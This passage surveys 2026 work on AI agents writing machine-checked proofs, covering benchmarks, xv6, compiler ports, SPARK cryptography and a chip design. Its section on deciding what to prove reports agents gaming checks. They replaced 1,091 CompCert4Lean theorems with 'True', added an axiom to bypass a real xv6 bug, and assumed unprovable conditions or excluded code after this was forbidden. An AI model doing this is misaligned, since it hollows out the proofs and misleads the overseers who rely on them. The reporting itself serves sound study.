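The special-purpose program helped the weaker models and held back the stronger ones. Part of the difference may come from the program's limit of 20 minutes or 20 steps per task, which the general agents did not have. The program was also cheaper, at $1.50 per task with Sonnet 4.5, so specialised methods may remain useful for saving money. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* describes a medium-sized model trained on programs from a collection of 6.9 million synthetic verified programs. The model offers a better balance of cost and success than commercial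 models such as Sonnet 4.5.

In 460 of the tasks, the human proof relies on helper lemmas, and the model normally receives their statements. When Yang and colleagues removed those statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92 to 87 percent and Sonnet 4.5's from 71 to 57 percent. The hardest project was a controller for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. Each of its tasks contains about 2,000 lines of specification. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 41 percent of the project's tasks, at an average cost of $96.

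### Whether the models remember the proofs

The proofs of seL4 and Iris are public, so a model's training data may include the deleted proof. Researchers usually test for this by comparing the model's proofs with the human ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 94 percent of AutoReal's proofs differed from the human versions, and Kan and colleagues found that all but trivial one-line proofs differed. The proofs that differed were not copied word for word, but a model could still have drawn on its training data for the lemma or invariant a proof needs and written the rest differently.

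Kan and colleagues also had their agent prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from the Rocq version of Iris to the Lean version, and it succeeded with all of them. There were no Lean proofs of these lemmas for it to reproduce, but Rocq proofs of the corresponding results did exist.

Current models can write new proofs about real systems, not just repeat memorised ones. The best evidence comes from VeruSAGE-Bench. One of its eight systems, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not public when the tested models were trained. Opus 4.5 proved 93 percent of the 157 Atmosphere tasks, almost the same as its rate across the whole benchmark. In an operating-system project, models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts had not yet finished.

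### Writing the code as well as the proof

All these tests supply the program, whereas *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write both the program and the proofs. The benchmark has 43 Lean repositories adapted from projects in Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq. The agent receives the data types, a list of functions to write, and specifications such as "a newly created account has a balance of zero". It has 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they meet every specification. In a second version, it receives working code and writes only the proofs.

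| Model | Repositories completed, code and proof | Repositories completed, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No model completed ten of the repositories in either version. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when the time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have raised their scores. All four results are also for models older than Claude Opus 5.5, which most of Philipp's agents used, so they may understate what agents can do now.

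GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories. If it had an independent 87.3 percent chance of proving each specification, it would complete a repository of average size, which has 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 attempts. It did far better than that because its failures were concentrated in a few repositories, nine of which had more than ten specifications left to prove. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not discovered. The success rate on individual specifications is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a system, because one missing invariant can block many proofs, and retrying each proof separately won't supply it.

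An agent that writes the code can choose code that is easy to verify. In five cases, across three repositories, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in these cases, but only 201 when they had to verify the original algorithms. The simpler programs were less efficient. For example, a sorting routine could compare every item with every other, which takes up to a trillion comparisons for a million items, while a good method needs about 20 million. A specification that covers only the result allows either method, so engineers would have to check the speed of a verified controller separately.

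The freedom to write their own code did not help the agents overall. Counting each model's attempt separately, there were 13 repositories they completed only when they wrote the code and 17 they completed only when they were given it. They usually settled on their code in the first half of the run, and when they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it instead of changing the code.

### Theorems that people have already corrected

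Almost every theorem in the seL4, Iris and Verus tests is true, because somebody has already proved it. In a new project, engineers often try to prove statements that are false, either because the code has a bug or because an invariant is too weak. They must then work out whether to change the code or the invariant. A lemma taken from seL4's finished proof already contains the right invariant, so a model that proves it has skipped much of the work on invariants, which took most of the developers' time.

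Benchmark designers sometimes make mistakes in the statements to be proved. Isabelle's tools found a counterexample to the goal in 23 of 241 failures that He and colleagues examined, probably because an assumption had been lost when the theorem was extracted from seL4. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code violates it, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

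An agent can use this method to report a contradiction in a specification, but not to report that a consistent specification leaves out something important. Ye and colleagues checked for such omissions by reviewing every specification by hand.

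## Whole systems verified by AI agents

In 2026, several researchers directed AI agents through whole verification projects, some of which began without finished theorems to prove. The projects covered an operating system, two compilers, a collection of security software and part of a chip design. The researchers wrote the accounts of this work themselves. Machines checked the proofs, so the main questions are what the theorems mean and how the researchers counted their effort.

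### A theorem about what the console prints

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It runs many programs at once on several processor cores, and it keeps its files consistent when the power fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with a group of AI agents in 102 days. Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors. The 102 days include building MachCSL, the framework for the proofs.

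Their main theorem describes a whole computer from the outside. The only events in it are the power going on or off and characters travelling to or from the console. The computer starts with the exact bytes of the compiled kernel in its memory and the exact bytes of the initial files on its disk. If the user then types

```
echo hello world
```

the system may respond only with "hello world" or with one of a few listed errors, for example when memory runs out. If the user types `echo again > f`, which stores the word "again" in a file, and restarts the computer, then `cat f | grep a` must print "again".

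This short statement rules out many faults. For the right words to appear, the shell has to start the echo program, the kernel has to load that program from the disk, and nothing else may overwrite its memory. The theorem covers every order in which eight cores, the disk and the interrupts can act, as well as a power failure at any moment.

Users can also run an unverified program inside a sandbox that prevents it from opening or deleting files. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the console until the next restart, because the program could print a fake prompt. It still guarantees that the program cannot corrupt the kernel and that the computer behaves normally after restarting.

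The theorem restricts the computer's output but does not require any, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it produces output. But they have no proof of progress, so a program might never get its turn on the processor. They also have no proof of confidentiality, so one program might be able to learn another's data. The kernel can also still stop, by design, when some of its internal tables are full.

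### Proving one core at a time

Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter that holds 5. Each core loads the value, adds one and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6, and one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock, but proving that the lock works by checking every possible order of events on eight cores would be infeasible.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which a proof must own a piece of memory before the code may read or write it. Only one proof can own the counter at a time. The invariant of the lock is that one of these two lines is always true:

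```
lock = 0, and the lock owns the counter
lock = 1, and the core that took the lock owns the counter
```

A core that changes the lock from 0 to 1 receives ownership of the counter and has to return it when it releases the lock. While the core holds the lock, its proof can treat the load, the addition and the store as an ordinary sequential program. Registers and devices have owners too. A general theorem combines the separate proofs into a statement about the whole machine that no longer involves ownership.

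In this setting, a function's specification is roughly that the processor can safely run forever from the start of the function if it can safely run forever from the point where the function returns. Whoever verifies the calling code has to prove that running from the return point is safe. Hoare triples do not fit well here, because a processor never finishes and an interrupt can divert it at almost any instruction.

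The proofs are about the kernel's machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of a table entry, and the compiler replaced this division with a shift and a multiplication by a 19-digit number. In 8-bit arithmetic, which discards multiples of 256, the same trick divides 35 by 5 by multiplying 35 by 205. The product is 7,175, and subtracting 28 × 256 leaves 7. The trick works only when the division leaves no remainder, and the xv6 proof had to show that it is correct where the compiler used it.

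### Bugs in the kernel and in the hardware model

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. A line of 1,023 or more bytes filled grep's buffer, so grep requested zero further bytes from the kernel. It treated the empty result as the end of the file and silently stopped searching.

Several of the kernel's bugs involved two things happening at once. For example, two parts of the kernel wrote to the console device without coordinating, so together they could overfill its buffer. Each part had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the device, which only one of them could have in the combined theorem. Two other bugs could not appear in QEMU, the emulator xv6's developers had used for testing. In one of them, a core could execute instructions that an earlier program had left in its cache, because the kernel never made the core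 discard them.

Sail, the official RISC-V model that the proof uses to describe the processor, also had a bug. Just after one core in the model deleted a memory page's entry from a table, another core could mark the page as used, which restored the entry. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug because they could not finish the proof, and Sail's developers agreed that it was an error. The tool that translates the model into Lean had a second bug. When it translated a condition "A and B", the result evaluated B even when A was false.

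A failed proof cannot reveal hardware behaviour that the model leaves out, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran 77 small test programs on QEMU, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and compared the results with the model. They found 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. However, their disk model carried out requests in order, whereas QEMU's disk could reorder them, so they had to correct the model and revise the proof of the disk driver.

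The tests also showed that the board keeps executing old instructions after a program has changed them in memory. The first published version of the model did not include this behaviour, so a proof based on it could not have shown that xv6 lacks an instruction to discard the old ones. The current model still allows less reordering of memory accesses than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not apply to every processor that follows the standard.

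### What the people and the agents did

Agents running in Claude Code wrote all 1.27 million lines of Rocq that tools did not generate automatically. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave them 6,058 instructions, with a median length of 13 words. A typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, counting parallel sessions separately, and about 9 percent of the session records are missing. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra.

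The longer instructions mostly concerned design. On their own, the agents described files as individual bytes on the disk, so every system call needed a separate argument about what a crash would do to those bytes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich required two layers of proof. The lower layer establishes that a group of disk writes takes effect all at once or not at all, so the upper layer deals only with files and directories. They also had to work out which function owns which shared data, because the agents reasoned poorly about concurrency until this was settled.

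Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal, which they could usually state only after seeing the agent fail. Three of the hardest parts needed three attempts.

Another remedy was to have agents criticise one another's designs. One agent had spent two days on the part of the kernel that holds disk blocks in memory. Two others reviewed its plan, and the three exchanged revisions about ten times within a few hours. The first agent then completed the proof in about two hours.

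### 240 lines of proof per line of source

The whole development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel's source. For seL4, the equivalent figure in 2009 was 23. The xv6 ratio depends heavily on what one counts:

| Part of the xv6 development | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of kernel source |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Everything except files that tools generated | 1,266,274 | 190 |
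| Specifications and proofs about the kernel itself | 724,667 | 109 |
| Proofs of individual kernel functions | 445,970 | 67 |

The figure in the last row is still almost three times seL4's, but the two proofs cover different things. Unlike the 2009 proof of seL4, the xv6 proof covers machine code on several cores, including the start-up code, the assembly code and the management of address translation. It also covers a file system, a disk that writes to memory on its own and, in the first two rows of the table, seven user programs. Researchers later proved confidentiality for seL4, but nobody has done so for xv6.

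Length also depends partly on style. Human authors like tactics that search for a proof because they save typing. The xv6 agents often replaced these tactics with long explicit arguments that Rocq can check faster. An agent later ported the whole development to Lean in about half as many lines, which would lower the ratio to about 120.

The comparison of labour is more informative. Two people worked for 102 days, a little over half a person-year, compared with about 11 person-years for the seL4 proof itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had advantages that the seL4 team lacked, including a mature logic for concurrent programs, a ready-made model of the processor and a kernel that one of them had helped to write. But their theorem covers much more of the machine. These advantages alone seem unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold difference, so the agents probably account for much of it.

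### Compiler proofs with a model to follow

The other two large proofs had human originals to work from. One concerns a step in CertiRocq (still called CertiCoq in the account of the work) that can give every intermediate result a name. The clamp controller's command would become roughly

```
let p = gain * error in
let r = clamp M p in
r
```

The proof must show that the rewritten program returns the same result as the original. Human experts had spent several months proving an alternative version of the rewriting step. Paraskevopoulou gave Claude Opus 4.6 the experts' proof as a template (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026). Guided in ordinary language, the model produced a new proof of about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou had attempted the same proof by hand but set it aside because of its complexity and a lack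 of time.

The agent also recognised that the human argument about programs that run for ever would not work for the new version, and proved a counterexample. The theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. This restriction matters less than it might, because Rocq normally requires functions to terminate.

In the other project, *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ported the core of CompCert, a verified compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean. The port took about six weeks, with one expert directing the agents. The corresponding Rocq files have 149,038 lines. The agents proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list, including CompCert's main correctness theorem. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, only three gave technical direction. Most of the others were about organising the work, such as which agent should do what.

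This is good evidence that agents can reconstruct a very large proof. It is weaker evidence that they could have created CompCert, because its developers had already found the invariants and shown that the theorem was provable. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years.

### Cryptography and network software in Ada

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) makes the clearest claim about how much human effort agents save. Agents wrote and verified cryptographic libraries, several network protocols and a messaging program, 77,700 lines of code in total. They used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is designed for verification. All 49,280 formulas that the tool GNATprove derived from the code were proved, nearly always by automatic solvers. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand.

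That estimate comes from one module, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a comparable version. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Philipp doubles the six hours to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions, which lowers the factor to 20. One comparison between a junior developer and an experienced supervisor is not enough to establish a general rate, and Philipp calls it illustrative only.

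The proofs for most of the collection are also much weaker than those of seL4 or CompCert. Agents proved that some components compute the right results, including the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange algorithm. For FrodoKEM, the other newer encryption schemes and all the network protocols, they mainly proved that the code has no run-time errors such as overflow. Philipp relied on tests for most other properties, including whether an attacker could learn a key from how long a calculation takes.

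### A chip design in five weeks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) covers the widest range of layers. Hickey directed five long-running agents over five weeks of evenings and weekends, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and the design of a RISC-V processor with some special-purpose circuits. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small chips for many customers at once.

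The proofs cover only part of the chip. The design submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288, or 31.9 percent, came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the circuits containing the other 614 in Verilog, an ordinary hardware language. The final design has 1,468 flip-flops. If only the same 288 come from checked designs, their share has fallen to about 20 percent. Hickey gives no figure for the final design because nobody has yet repeated the analysis that traces each flip-flop to its source.

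Even for the checked circuits, the Lean proof ends before the physical layout. Solvers compared the later descriptions with one another, and the behaviour of the silicon is an assumption. Hickey says the result demonstrates that one person can connect all these layers, and calls the hardware modest. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods who once built a proof assistant, so the five weeks are a poor guide to how long an ordinary engineer would need.

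Hickey claims more broadly that verification now increases productivity, because a person can direct agents without reading their proofs. This is plausible for anyone who needs a proof. To show that it holds for software in general, someone would have to build a similar system without proofs and compare the development time and faults of the two.

### Deciding what to prove

All of these projects had safeguards against mistakes in the statements to be proved. The starkest mistakes were in CompCert4Lean, where agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the single word "True". The project had still built without errors, because Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately. Reviewers found the replacements when they compared the Lean theorems with the Rocq originals, before most of the proof work began. Wang and colleagues completed 11 broad rounds of review before trusting the statements.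 They also compared the two compilers on more than 18,000 programs and found no differences in the intermediate code they examined.

A new system, unlike a port, has no original to check its theorem statements against. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed for a time that their agents had nearly proved that files survive a power failure. The theorem was true but useless, because it assumed that the computer received a fresh copy of the original disk at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in the project's notes, but these were so long (165,505 lines by the end) that neither researcher had read that part. They learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to file away the finished tasks.

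A statement can also be right but omit something that matters. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, both computers derive keys by combining several values in a fixed order. Philipp's agent swapped two of them. The code still passed every proof because the proofs covered only run-time errors. It also completed the initial exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, because that stage did not use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Similarly, the agent's version of FrodoKEM encoded two bits at a time, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest setting. Published test values for the larger settings revealed the mistake.

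When agents could not complete a proof, they sometimes added assumptions or excluded code. One added an axiom to the xv6 proof to get past a real bug in the kernel, and an automatic report on the theorem's assumptions exposed the axiom. Philipp's agent set GNATprove to assume conditions that it could not prove. When the instructions forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so a person still has to judge each case.

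Reading the statements takes work, even for xv6. Its main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines that describe the RISC-V processor, while the kernel's source is 6,657 lines long. So Turner's 1979 complaint that a specification is about as long as its program partly applies. But 3,036 of the 4,627 lines describe the rest of the computer and its initial disk, and much of that could be reused for other systems. The other 1,591 lines describe what the commands may print.

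Hickey's method is meant to make this reading easier. Along with each specification, the agents write simpler statements and prove that these follow from it. For the function that returns the larger of two integers, one such statement would be that the answer for 42 and 37 is 42. The same check exposed the flaw in Blanchard's first specification, but here the result is a theorem. Such theorems help a reader see that a specification is at least as strong as it appears, but they cannot reveal a missing requirement that nobody thought to check for.

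### Checking time and upkeep

An agent learns whether a proof works only when the checker has finished. Checking the whole xv6 development took about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Most attempts needed only part of that, but changing a specification used throughout the kernel was slow. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich began verifying the user programs, they found that their system call specifications were too weak. They discovered the weaknesses one at a time, and each correction took on the order of an hour. Philipp found that a full run of GNATprove takes hours, and saw no difference in quality after changing from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

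Faster checking may let agents try more ideas. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean version of CompCert and another 24 for the Rocq version, keeping the correctness theorem in both. It completed 106 compiler variants with their proofs in Lean and 40 in Rocq. Across 29 small tests, programs compiled by the best Lean variant took 11.7 percent less time to run than those compiled by the original compiler. The best Rocq variant reduced running time by 2.3 percent. Each version had only one trial, and the two starting compilers already differed slightly, so faster checking may not explain Lean's advantage. The Lean port of xv6 also checks about five times faster than the Rocq version.

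Proofs have become easier to maintain in some respects. The xv6 proof covers the exact machine code, so a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the source 26 times, and the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person. Few human teams would accept such a design, because they would have to repair the proofs after every compilation.

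Updates that changed meaning took longer. The longest added a check to the source, which changed a specification and many addresses, and took the agents 12.2 hours. Adopting a corrected version of the RISC-V model took 10.9 hours. Both times are short compared with the person-year that one change to seL4 required, but the updates were made within about three months, when both researchers knew the whole design well. Agents also had much more difficulty revising existing specifications and proofs than writing new ones, and needed close supervision when revising. In FrodoKEM, Philipp's agent repeated the same logic for each variant of the scheme, so a later change might have to be made several times. Nobody yet knows how hard such developments will be to maintain over the long term.

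### Software for moving machines

None of these projects verified software for a robot, drone or vehicle. Some produced parts that an engineer could use in one, such as encryption for a radio link or a better-verified translation from Rocq to C. xv6 would be a poor choice for a flight controller, because the theorem proved about it does not guarantee that any program runs on time.

Agents could apply the same methods to a controller and a model of its vehicle, but the model would be harder to validate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could run a test program on a computer and compare every byte of the result with their model. A model of brakes and roads can't be checked that exactly, and using agents to write proofs faster does not reduce the need to measure real brakes and roads.
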